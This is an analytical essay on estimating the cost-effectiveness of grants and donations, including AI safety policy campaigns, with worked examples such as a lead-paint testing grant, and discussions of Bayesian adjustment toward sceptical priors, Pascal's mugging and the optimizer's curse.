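value per dollar = (chance that the policy is adopted × yearly effect if adopted × years by which the grant brings it forward × share of the credit) ÷ cost

The chain counts only the years by which the grant brings the policy forward, because somebody would probably have won the policy eventually. It includes a share of the credit because officials, politicians and other campaigners also help bring the policy about.

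### Cheaper tests for lead paint

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published several of its back-of-the-envelope calculations, or BOTECs, the rough cost-effectiveness models that grantmakers build for single grants. One covered a grant of about $350,000 for a handheld X-ray device that detects lead in paint. Existing tests need expensive equipment and skilled staff. The grant paid a non-profit to check the device against laboratory results on 200 to 300 painted samples, and to help one government start using it. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives these inputs:

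| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the device becomes a published reference method | 50% | 40%–75% |
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 5% | 5%–20% |
| Share of the burden in countries that then adopt the device | 20% | 10%–40% |
| Cut in exposure from paint in those countries | 32% | 13%–66% |
| Yearly cost of lead in poorer countries | $2.3 trillion | |
| Credit due to whoever develops the method | 10% | 5%–20% |
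| Years by which the grant speeds this up | 8 | |
| Open Philanthropy's share of the credit for development | 80% | |

The 32% cut in leaded paint combines a 20% cut by licensed manufacturers, who make 60% of it, with a 50% cut by small informal producers, who make the rest. The ends of its range come from setting all of these figures to their worst values or all to their best.

Multiplying the first four lines gives a 0.16% cut in the lead burden, worth about $3.65 billion a year. Applying the last three lines reduces that to $2.3 billion. Dividing by the cost gives about 6,500 units of value per dollar, where one unit is the good done by giving $1 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. At the time, Open Philanthropy required a little over 2,000 units per dollar.

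Only the estimate of lead's yearly harm is based on much data. It is the product of 117 million births, an average blood lead level of 5 micrograms per decilitre, and a value for the harm from each microgram per decilitre, which draws on evidence about lead's effects on later health and income. Most of the other inputs are judgements about what inspectors, governments and paint makers will do.

The calculation correctly applies the 50% chance of success only once, though this is easy to miss. The 0.16% is already the average of a 0.32% cut if the device becomes a reference method and no cut if it doesn't. Treating 0.16% as the effect of success and multiplying by 50% again would give about 3,300.

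The 80% is harder to justify. Open Philanthropy divides by the project's total cost, so it should count the project's full benefit, as it does in its other examples. Without that deduction, the result is about 8,300. The deduction makes sense only if it accounts for other people's work on the method that isn't included in the $350,000.

Open Philanthropy notes that moving any one input to the pessimistic end of its range still leaves the grant above 2,000. Moving two can bring it below that. For example, the result is about 1,600 if countries with only 10% of the burden adopt the device and its developers deserve only 5% of the credit. The full range runs from about 540, with every input at its worst, to about 330,000, with every input at its best.

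Those figures keep the speed-up fixed at eight years because Open Philanthropy gives no range for it. Most of its models of research grants assume two to seven years, and at two years the lead grant again comes to about 1,600. Nobody can observe a speed-up, because that would require knowing when the policy would have arrived without the grant. For a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug against tuberculosis, Open Philanthropy first assumed a speed-up of one year. More than a year after making the grant, it thought three years was closer, a change that by itself triples the estimate. One reason was that the researcher had few other sources of funding.

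### When nobody knows what the law would do

If regulators get lead out of paint, children will absorb less of it, and researchers have a fair idea of how much good that does. They have no comparable estimate for an AI law. People who agree that a bill will pass may still disagree about whether it would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, a ten-thousandth or none.

The most complete public attempt is Neyman (2025), *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the act, which sets safety rules for large AI developers, and announced a run for Congress in October 2025. Neyman first estimated how a donation would affect the election. He put the chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of winning one more vote at about $300. So $300,000 would buy a 1.6% chance of changing the result, or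 about $190,000 per percentage point. He judged money given on the first day to be 2.5 times as valuable, because strong early totals attract endorsements. After a 10% adjustment in case a well-funded Bores provoked more spending against him, the estimate was $85,000 per percentage point.

Neyman then estimated what a win would do to existential risk:

- Wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would change the risk by 5 percentage points.
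- Congress accounts for 10% of what the government does about AI.
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- He might do as much good again in other roles, such as a cabinet post, which doubles the total.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 5,000, or two basis points. A certain win would be worth $8.5 million at Neyman's price, so each basis point costs about $4.3 million. That is about $5 per life if we count only people alive today, compared with $3,700 for the nets in Ituri.

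Michael Dickens rebuilt the election half in *Epistemic spot check* and found it very reasonable. He put the middle half of plausible costs at $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, a wider range than Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000, mainly because the price of a vote is very uncertain. He thought 5 to 10 hours of further research would help narrow the range. He did not estimate how much a seat in Congress would lower the risk, leaving that for "another day".

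No amount of reading would much improve the second half of the calculation. If the 5%, 10% and 2% are each three times too high, the cost per basis point rises to about $115 million. The effect could also be negative. A commenter on Neyman's post admired the calculation but was troubled that Bores had defended safety rules as a way to win the AI race. Such a politician might make modest regulation more likely but strong regulation less likely.

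Dickens also thought 10% was too little to allow for opposing money. A week before the June 2026 primary, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a group funded by investors in OpenAI had spent more than $7 million against Bores, and that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him. The 10% should cover only spending provoked by the donations, and the opposing group was apparently reacting to Bores's legislation, so these figures don't show that 10% was wrong. But $7 million would buy about 23,000 votes at Neyman's price, in a district where about 90,000 people usually vote in the primary. By spring, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman thought a very close result had become more likely, which would make each extra vote more valuable.

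### A campaign's own odds

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, has published an estimate for the first link in the chain. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give the group about a 10% chance of winning a ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They wrote the piece to raise money, and say in a footnote that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling.

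The same footnote lists six barriers. They include keeping a good internal culture at ControlAI while it grows very fast, and making the issue one of the ten most prominent in the United States and a few other major countries. Finally, the major powers have to join the ban, or a coalition has to be strong enough to deter those that stay out. For a 10% chance of clearing all six barriers, the chance of clearing each one, given success at the earlier ones, has to average about 68%. If each chance is 50%, the chance of clearing all six is 1.6%.

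By ControlAI's figures, the first $50 million a year buys 10 percentage points and the next $450 million buys 20, so the later money buys less than a quarter as much per dollar. Converting either figure into basis points would require at least three more guesses: how many years the spending lasts, how likely a ban is without ControlAI, and how much of the risk a ban would remove.

### One percentage point, for $1 billion or $100 billion

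Another approach is to estimate the value of better decisions by powerful institutions, rather than the value of individual laws. The Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement*, from early 2022, did this for 41 bodies, including the US National Security Council, OpenAI and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. Its model had more than 1,700 variables, and the study took 250 to 300 hours.

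The project started from an 8% existential risk over the next century and estimated that well-funded efforts at all 41 institutions could reduce it by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten institutions accounted for more than 70% of that reduction. In its summary, the project wrote that $100 million a year could eliminate up to a tenth of all existential risk over a century.

A reader asked how long the $100 million a year would last and how many institutions it covered. The answer changes the result a hundredfold:

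| Reading | Total cost | Cost per basis point, if the risk falls by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year for ten years | $1 billion | $10 million |
| $100 million a year for a century | $10 billion | $100 million |
| $100 million a year for a century at each of ten institutions | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The project's lead author replied that the model assumed a single commitment of $100 million per institution, so the lowest-cost interpretation was correct. That fits the published numbers, since ten institutions at $100 million each cost $1 billion and account for about 0.84 points. The reader still called it quite optimistic.

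The model is optimistic partly by design. Effective Institutions Project describes its figures as something like an upper bound on what anyone could achieve at these institutions, and the figures leave out the chance that a campaign does accidental harm. In the model, spending $100 million halves the risk that depends on the Executive Office of the President, and 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway. The project had not yet worked out what the money would pay for. It cared more about ranking the institutions than about the absolute numbers, but a donor comparing this work with bed nets would need the absolute numbers.

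### What happened to a climate estimate

Climate policy should be easier to model, because a campaign's results can be expressed in tonnes of greenhouse gas. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, estimated the cost-effectiveness of the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that lobbies for cleaner energy. The optimistic estimate for future projects was 31.4 tonnes avoided per dollar, or about 3 cents a tonne. By comparison, reforestation avoids about 0.3 tonnes per dollar.

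Johannes Ackva, who leads Founders Pledge's climate work, later disowned the analysis. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* quotes him as saying it "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions". Ackva gave a 95% range of $0.0001 to $10 per tonne for the organisation's climate fund, which has made two grants to the Task Force. The two ends of that range were also informed guesses.

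The ends of that range differ by a factor of 100,000. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 3.2 cents, almost the same as the old optimistic figure. But because the range is so wide, the average number of tonnes avoided per dollar is 2,340, about 74 times the median. A donor who goes by expected value would therefore find the fund far more attractive after Ackva acknowledged this uncertainty than the Task Force had looked before. According to the post, 2,340 is probably too high.

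### Dividing the credit

Suppose two groups campaign for a law worth 100 units of good, and it will pass only if both campaign. Each can truthfully say that the law would not have passed without its work. If each claims all 100 units, the claims add up to 200.

Funders can waste money if a law needs two campaigns to pass and each funder credits its own campaign with the law's full value. Say the law is worth $100 million and each campaign costs $60 million. A funder who expects somebody else to pay for the other campaign will calculate that $60 million buys $100 million of good. If two funders reason this way, they spend $120 million on something worth $100 million.

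The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total so that the shares add up. It imagines the groups joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. When both groups are essential, whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each gets 50. Now suppose that group A would have had a 40% chance of winning alone and group B a 10% chance, while together they are certain to win:

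| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds if it arrives first | 40 | 10 | |
| Adds if it arrives second | 90 | 60 | |
| Claim based on "without us" | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Shapley value | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The 40% and the 10% describe campaigns that never took place. Ten groups can be combined in 1,023 ways, and only one result can be observed. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that this rules the method out for most attempts at social change. Such efforts often achieve little until they reach a tipping point, which nobody can locate in advance. Foot-binding in China lasted about a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough families had given it up. An evaluator looking at the campaign's results just before that point would have judged it a failure.

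A modeller can still make an estimate when the tipping point is unknown, by spreading probability over the places where it might be. Neyman did this with the election, where one extra vote has a very small chance of changing the result. But a campaign for the first law of its kind lacks an election's known threshold and long record of past margins.

The Shapley value isn't always the right guide to a decision either. If somebody has already paid for the first $60 million campaign and can't get the money back, funding the second produces the whole $100 million of good. A funder who compared the second campaign's $60 million cost with its Shapley value of $50 million would wrongly refuse.

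In practice, grantmakers choose a percentage. Open Philanthropy gave one animal welfare group 80% of the credit for the national corporate pledges it had led and 10% for global ones, though it admitted that such splits are highly uncertain. The 10% in the lead-paint model is the same kind of judgement. If regulators would act as soon as they had a cheap test but would otherwise do nothing for eight years, the whole benefit depends on the grant and the result is about 65,000. The 10% is more sensible if enforcement takes the regulators' money and staff from other useful work, which the model otherwise leaves out.

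### Forecasting with and without the money

In summer 2026 the company FutureSearch tried to estimate directly what a donation changes. It ran its AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July. For each one, the system forecast the chance of a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. It made an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants. The employee who published the results said he hoped to show the tool's usefulness to donors.

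Every outcome had to be a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and was taken by an outsider who relied on the project's new work. The table shows six of the 18 and the cost per added percentage point, calculated from the published figures.

| Proposal | Outcome | Request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
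| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | $57,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents use its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | $320,000 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | $56,000 |
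| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

ControlAI had the largest gain of the 18, at 31 percentage points, and Timaeus and the Tarbell Center had the smallest, at 3. A strong project can have a small gain if it is likely to reach its outcome without the donation. This was true of the Tarbell Center, partly because the forecasts allow for other donors stepping in. Returns in the forecasts also fall as a donation grows. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points, and the next $750,000 adds 16.

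As FutureSearch acknowledged, the gains are not comparable across proposals because the outcomes differ in importance. The outcomes also differ in difficulty, and choosing a harder or easier target for the same group would change its gain. Money can make little difference to an outcome that is nearly certain or nearly impossible. FutureSearch left out proposals that did not fit the question, such as the venue Mox.

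By 2029 anyone will be able to check whether 250 parliamentarians signed. But each group will have raised only one sum of money, so at most one of its three forecasts can be tested, and nobody will be able to test the 31-point difference that a donor would be paying for.

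## Adjusting estimates toward a sceptical prior

Nobody can check most estimates for AI work against results, so a donor has to decide in advance how much to trust them. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should combine every estimate with a prior about how much good such projects usually do. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the answer should stay to the prior. He thought this applied even to rough estimates that are as likely to be too low as too high, which many people consider good enough to act on. Statisticians call this method a Bayesian adjustment, and GiveWell's heavy discount on the deworming trial is one example.

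Karnofsky illustrated the idea with two restaurants, a new one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website, handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

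### The formula

Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

adjusted value = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The formula averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by one over its variance (s² for the prior and e² for the estimate).

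Suppose a donor measures good done per dollar in multiples of what a typical charity achieves, and has a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 gets the same weight as the prior, so the adjusted value is halfway between 1 and 10, at 5.5. An estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000 gets a millionth of the prior's weight, so the adjusted value is about 1.001. The second estimate is 100 times higher, but it gives the donor almost no reason to think the project is better than average.

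Karnofsky thought the second case was typical of back-of-the-envelope calculations, where the error grows with the estimate. He wrote that he would have suspected a mistake if he had calculated that bed nets saved a life for $0.0001. His follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, shows how independent estimates help. With the same prior, one estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives an adjusted value of 1.09. Four independent estimates with the same value and error give 1.35, and a hundred give 5.5. He concluded that when information is poor, donors should look for new ways to check a charity's claims before trying to refine the number. The central estimates for AI safety are too closely related for combining them to help much.

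### The same adjustment on a logarithmic scale

Modellers usually estimate cost-effectiveness by multiplying several guesses, so errors tend to multiply the result by some factor rather than add a fixed amount to it. A logarithmic scale suits such errors. Suppose a donor's prior is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so the donor expects about two-thirds of projects to be within a factor of three of the typical one. Suppose also that one project's estimate is 1,000, with a standard error of one order of magnitude.

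On this scale the prior is at 0 and the estimate at 3. Their variances are 0.25 and 1, so the prior gets four times the estimate's weight, and the weighted average is 0.6. Converting back gives a median of about 4. A donor who goes by expected value should use the mean, which is about 6.8.

An AI project can easily have an estimate of 1,000 on a scale where GiveWell's cash benchmark is 1 and nets that save a life for $3,700 are 16. A project that costs about $47 million per basis point of risk reduction is at roughly 1,000, counting only people alive today. That cost lies between the central figures of Sempere and of Denkenberger and colleagues.

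The estimate for nets needs adjusting too. GiveWell's range for its nationwide net grant implies an error of a little under half an order of magnitude. The table shows the adjusted means for three priors that differ only in the assumed variation between projects.

| Standard deviation of the prior | AI project estimated at 1,000x | Nets estimated at 16x |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an order of magnitude | 1.8x | 2.3x |
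| Half an order | 6.8x | 6.5x |
| One order | 119x | 16x |

None of the three priors is obviously unreasonable. Nets do better under the narrowest, nets and the AI project are about equal under the middle one, and the AI project is more than seven times as good as nets under the widest.

Karnofsky declined to state his own prior. He did not know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with every attempt to do good, and he had no average for any of these groups. He trusted his intuition more than any prior he could write down and justify. BeerAdvocate had an average rating across all beers, but the number of imaginary reviews it added, ten, was still arbitrary. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

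David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell post, tried to work out the priors behind a disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities. He started from a published estimate of about $100 per life for treating schistosomiasis and assumed it was among the best 5% of results. On that assumption, a typical charity saves a life for $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, or for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

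### Heavy tails

Carl Shulman objected to the normal prior in the comments on Karnofsky's follow-up. Under a normal distribution, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is less than one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Someone who held a normal prior would have to attribute the success of smallpox vaccination to error or fraud, even in hindsight.

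Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives saved. He had used one to keep the mathematics simple, and thought a log-normal prior, which is normal on a logarithmic scale, was defensible. The philosopher Toby Ord thought even a log-normal prior made extreme successes such as smallpox vaccination too unlikely. Such a prior also assigns zero probability to projects that do harm.

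A Pareto distribution, or power law, has a heavier tail. The chance of a value of at least X is proportional to 1 ÷ X^α, so when α is 1.5, projects at least ten times as good are about 32 times as rare. The table applies a prior of each shape, all with a median of 1, to increasingly high estimates. The normal column uses an error as large as the estimate, and the other two use an error of one order of magnitude.

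| Estimate | Normal prior | Log-normal prior, half an order | Pareto prior, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 6.8 | 12 |
| 1 million | 1.000001 | 27 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.000000001 | 107 | 5 million |

With the normal prior, a higher estimate brings the adjusted estimate closer to 1. With the log-normal prior, each thousandfold increase in the estimate raises the adjusted estimate about fourfold. The Pareto prior divides every very high estimate by about 200, so an astronomical estimate remains astronomical. The choice between the log-normal and Pareto priors matters little for an estimate of 1,000 but enormously for estimates that count future generations.

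Karnofsky expected his conclusions to hold for any prior in which the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. The Pareto prior in the table meets that condition, but under it the adjusted value keeps rising with the estimate. His conclusion also requires the error to grow with the estimate, so that a project estimated at a billion is as likely to be average as one estimated at 1,000. Ord doubted that errors grow so fast. If the error in the normal case grew only with the square root of the estimate, an estimate of 1,000 would give an adjusted value of about 2, and higher estimates would never lower it.

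### Priors that resist all evidence

Shulman used what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument" to show what a thin-tailed prior implies. If humanity survives to build a vast and lasting civilisation, then some past work, such as tracking asteroids, was immensely cost-effective. A normal prior makes such cost-effectiveness practically impossible, and Shulman thought a log-normal one did too. Anyone who holds such a prior must conclude that humanity will die out early or never achieve much. Even if they watched spacecraft settle the galaxy, they would have to conclude that they had gone mad. Shulman thought it absurd to predict humanity's future from a belief about charities.

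Steven Kaas developed these objections in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), an essay funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Kaas asks the reader to imagine a coin that always lands heads if humanity has an enormous future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. Each head in a row doubles the odds that such a future exists. A person who would reach even odds after 40 heads must have started with a probability of about one in a trillion. That probability is far too high to cancel Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, about 100 trillion times the number of people alive today.

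Kaas also argued that only an extreme prior could make existential-risk work worse than international aid. He cited an estimate that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar, counting only people alive today. Suppose that either such an estimate is exactly right or the work saves no one. Nets at $3,700 per life would then be the better choice only if the estimate had less than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right. But eight lives per dollar is far above most published estimates. At $47 million per basis point, the break-even chance is about 1 in 60. A donor who gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right should prefer the nets, and that is not an extreme view. The coin argument is a serious problem for people who want a prior to cancel out the value of future generations, but not for those who doubt that a particular grant will work.

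The adjustment can also count the same doubt twice. Karnofsky's formula treats an estimate as a raw measurement, but Kaas points out that the person who made it may already have lowered it because the first result looked too good to be true. GiveWell builds sceptical deductions into its model of nets, so the table comparing nets with an AI project probably discounts nets too much.

### Pascal's mugging

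In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward or threatens enormous harm. However unlikely the victim thinks the claim is, the mugger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Even if the victim assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, a promise of X has an expected value of 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases.

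Karnofsky offered his formula as a solution. With a prior mean of 0 and an error as large as the claimed value, X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is highest when X is 1 and shrinks towards zero as X grows. Under this formula, a threat to one person deserves more attention than a threat to trillions.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) examines a similar idea through a dialogue between Pascal and his friend Arnauld, in which Pascal may misjudge the probability that a mugger is honest. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, half have a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The true chance that a mugger he meets is honest is then about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he thinks at the time.

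If a mugger who seems to be the more honest kind offers Pascal a reward that seems worth 1.5 times his wallet, the offer is really worth only 0.75 wallets, and Pascal should refuse it. A mugger who seems to be the less honest kind has to promise 10,000 times as much for the offer to seem equally good, and that offer is really worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who look honest and pay those who look dishonest, which he admits is bizarre.

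Russell then gives Pascal some ability to judge. Pascal's prior is centred on a probability of 10^−16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates have an error of three orders. In the dialogue, Arnauld advises him to divide an estimate of one in a trillion by 225. This division would protect him from an offer that seems worth 100 times his wallet, but not from one that seems worth 1,000 times his wallet.

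The 225 seems to be a mistake, because the published figures match a calculation that uses one over the variance, while the formula for the mean requires the variance itself. With the variance, the median probability is about 1 in 590 trillion, but the mean is 2.6 in a trillion. Pascal should therefore multiply his estimate by 2.6, so the adjustment makes him more likely to accept the mugger's offer. The dialogue's more general conclusion, that a large enough offer will always overcome an adjustment of this kind, still holds.

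Arnauld compares Pascal's problem with a choice between nets against fever and a project to build "magical machines" that might help far more people. The donor may misjudge a tiny probability even when nobody is trying to cheat them. How much to discount the project depends on the kinds of mistakes the donor tends to make, so a fixed rule such as "always divide by 100" has no basis in the mathematics.

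### Applying one prior to every cause

In *On Priors* (2016), Michael Dickens tried to apply the same adjustment to causes as different as cash transfers and AI safety. He set the median project equal to the direct effects of GiveDirectly's cash transfers. His raw estimates were 11 for the Against Malaria Foundation (with an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude), 20,000 for campaigns to improve the lives of farm animals (0.8 orders) and 10^40 for AI safety (2 orders). The table shows some of the results.

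| Prior | Malaria nets | Animal campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, half an order | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Log-normal, one order | 9.0 | 420 | 10^8 |
| Log-normal, one and a half orders | 10 | 2,200 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 6.8 | 34 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 9.4 | 2,700 | 3 × 10^34 |

The log-normal results are medians. The mean for AI safety in the first row would be about 420. AI safety comes first in every row, but its lead over nets ranges from a factor of about 40 to more than 10^33.

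Dickens chose the first row. He had reasonably firm intuitions about nets and hoped to use them to set a prior he could apply to AI safety. He would have been indifferent between giving $1 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly. The Pareto prior with an α of 3 fits that range slightly better than the prior he chose, but it makes AI safety hundreds of trillions of times more valuable. He rejected it largely because he found that result implausible. He therefore relied partly on his intuition about AI safety to choose the prior that was supposed to correct that intuition, and he conceded that this was not great reasoning.

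The assumed error matters just as much. Dickens had earlier used wider errors, including four orders of magnitude for AI safety, but decided that using them counted his scepticism twice. With those wider errors and the prior he chose, AI safety falls from 225 to about 4, nets score about 3, and the animal campaigns rank highest at about 7.

In the spreadsheet he published soon afterwards, Dickens also counted the effects of animal advocacy on the far future. His raw estimate for AI safety was about 100 times higher than the one for animal advocacy but much less certain. After the adjustment, animal advocacy was about twice as good. AI safety regained the lead only when he widened the prior to three orders of magnitude. The adjustment had not offset an arithmetic error of several orders of magnitude in a third estimate, so persuading AI researchers to care about animals ranked above both until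 he found the mistake.

Shulman objected to fixing the shape of the prior in advance. Evidence that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, for example, is also evidence that some actions have very large effects, and a donor should be able to learn from it. He proposed spreading belief over several priors and updating their weights as evidence comes in. Mixing priors helps donors respond to evidence, but it also brings back the enormous numbers. If a donor gives the Pareto prior with an α of 3 a 10% weight, AI safety comes out nearly 10^16 times as cost-effective as cash.

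### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky described a less formal way to limit the influence of weak arguments than running every estimate through a formula, which he never meant donors to do. A sequence thinker builds one model, puts a best guess into each part and accepts the result, while a cluster thinker considers a decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. The cluster thinker then weighs the conclusions by how likely each is to survive further investigation.

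His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle space. The sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice, to allow for optimistic evidence and for doubts about the organisation. They cut the estimate for space by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, for similar reasons and because experts and past experience favour vaccines. The space charity still wins if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times higher, which can easily happen when the estimate counts future generations.

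The cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak point in favour of space. Expert opinion, past experience and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccines, and the cluster thinker trusts these more and so chooses vaccines. Karnofsky calls limiting the uncertain argument's influence in this way "sandboxing". A shaky claim that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally shaky claim that it is 10 times better.

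He gives reasons to expect better decisions from this. One missing step can make a long chain of reasoning go badly wrong, and missing steps usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. Good forecasters combine models so that no single one dominates. If one component of a forecast differed from the others by a factor of 10^10, its builders would look for a coding error. Sequence thinking also draws attention to whichever input dominates the model, such as the value of settling space, which is often the input people can learn least about.

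The drawback is that nobody else can easily check the weights. A cluster thinker who dislikes a conclusion can always call the argument for it fragile. The perspectives may also overlap, since experts often base their opinions on the same past experience. The cap on uncertain arguments also discards information about scale. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2011 post warned that causes may really differ by many orders of magnitude, and that people often fail to grasp such differences intuitively.

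Karnofsky accepted much of this. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and lets other people find the mistakes in them, and he recommended cluster thinking mainly for the final choice. He also admitted that he initially resisted longtermists' views about the most worrying catastrophic risks, because the views seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He came to take them seriously after learning how much work had gone into them.

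## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A Bayesian adjustment deals with one estimate at a time, but donors usually compare many projects and fund the one that looks best. An error that raises a project's estimate also moves it up the ranking, so the top project's estimate is probably too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the chosen project tends to fall short of its estimate even when none of the individual estimates is biased.

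Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a standard error of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, to 1.54 with ten and about 2 with 30.

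*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that if we choose the option with the highest of a set of unbiased estimates, its estimate will on average be at least as high as its true value, and higher if there is any chance of choosing wrongly. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which on average equals the best option's true value. The option we choose can't be worth more than that.

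The expected overestimate is largest when the three options have equal true values, because their estimates then differ only through error. In the table, the true values are evenly spaced and the standard error stays at 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

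The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. The old figures seem to compare the winning estimate with the value of the best option rather than the chosen one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that these two measures differ by exactly the value lost by sometimes picking the wrong option, which is 0.32 here.

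### Rough estimates rise to the top

The problem gets worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose five options are worth 10 each and their estimates have a standard error of 1, while another five are worth 5 each and their estimates have a standard error of 10. A donor who funds the option with the highest estimate will pick one of the rough options about 79% of the time. The highest estimate averages about 17, but the chosen option is worth about 6 on average. A donor who ignored the rough options would get 10.

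*The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulates a more realistic case, in which the true values vary too. The number of lives each of 30 projects saves per $1 million is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. When the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50, the highest estimate is typically about 50 lives too high, but the donor still picks the best project slightly more than half the time.

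In a second version, 15 of the projects are "speculative". They are no better or worse on average, but the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 200. A speculative project now has the highest estimate 93% of the time, and a grounded one would usually have been better. Over ten thousand runs, a donor who considered only the grounded projects saved nearly twice as many lives as one who always chose the project with the highest estimate.

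A follow-up by the same writer changed the assumptions one at a time, mostly with the larger error for every project:

- **Pessimistic estimators.** To cancel the curse, they would have to underestimate every project by about 350 lives, although the best one saves only about 200. Even that corrects only the forecast. Subtracting the same number from every project leaves the ranking as it was, so the donor makes the same mistakes.
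- **Distributions that are not normal.** Skewing the true values made little difference. Giving them a very long tail nearly removed the curse, because the best project was then so far ahead that ordinary errors could not hide it. The experiment kept the errors normal, but titotal expects long-tailed errors to make the curse worse.
- **Portfolios.** Splitting the money among several top projects reduced the overestimate but also the number of lives saved. It helped when a single project had an error ten times larger than the rest and nobody knew which one. It did not help when the errors varied smoothly from 1 to 200.

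The second result matters most for AI safety. People who favour AI safety work often argue that a few projects are enormously better than the rest, which would make the curse milder. But modellers multiply several guesses to reach their estimates, so the errors also have a long tail, and nobody has measured whether it is longer than the tail of the projects' true values.

### Nets and AI safety in one ranking

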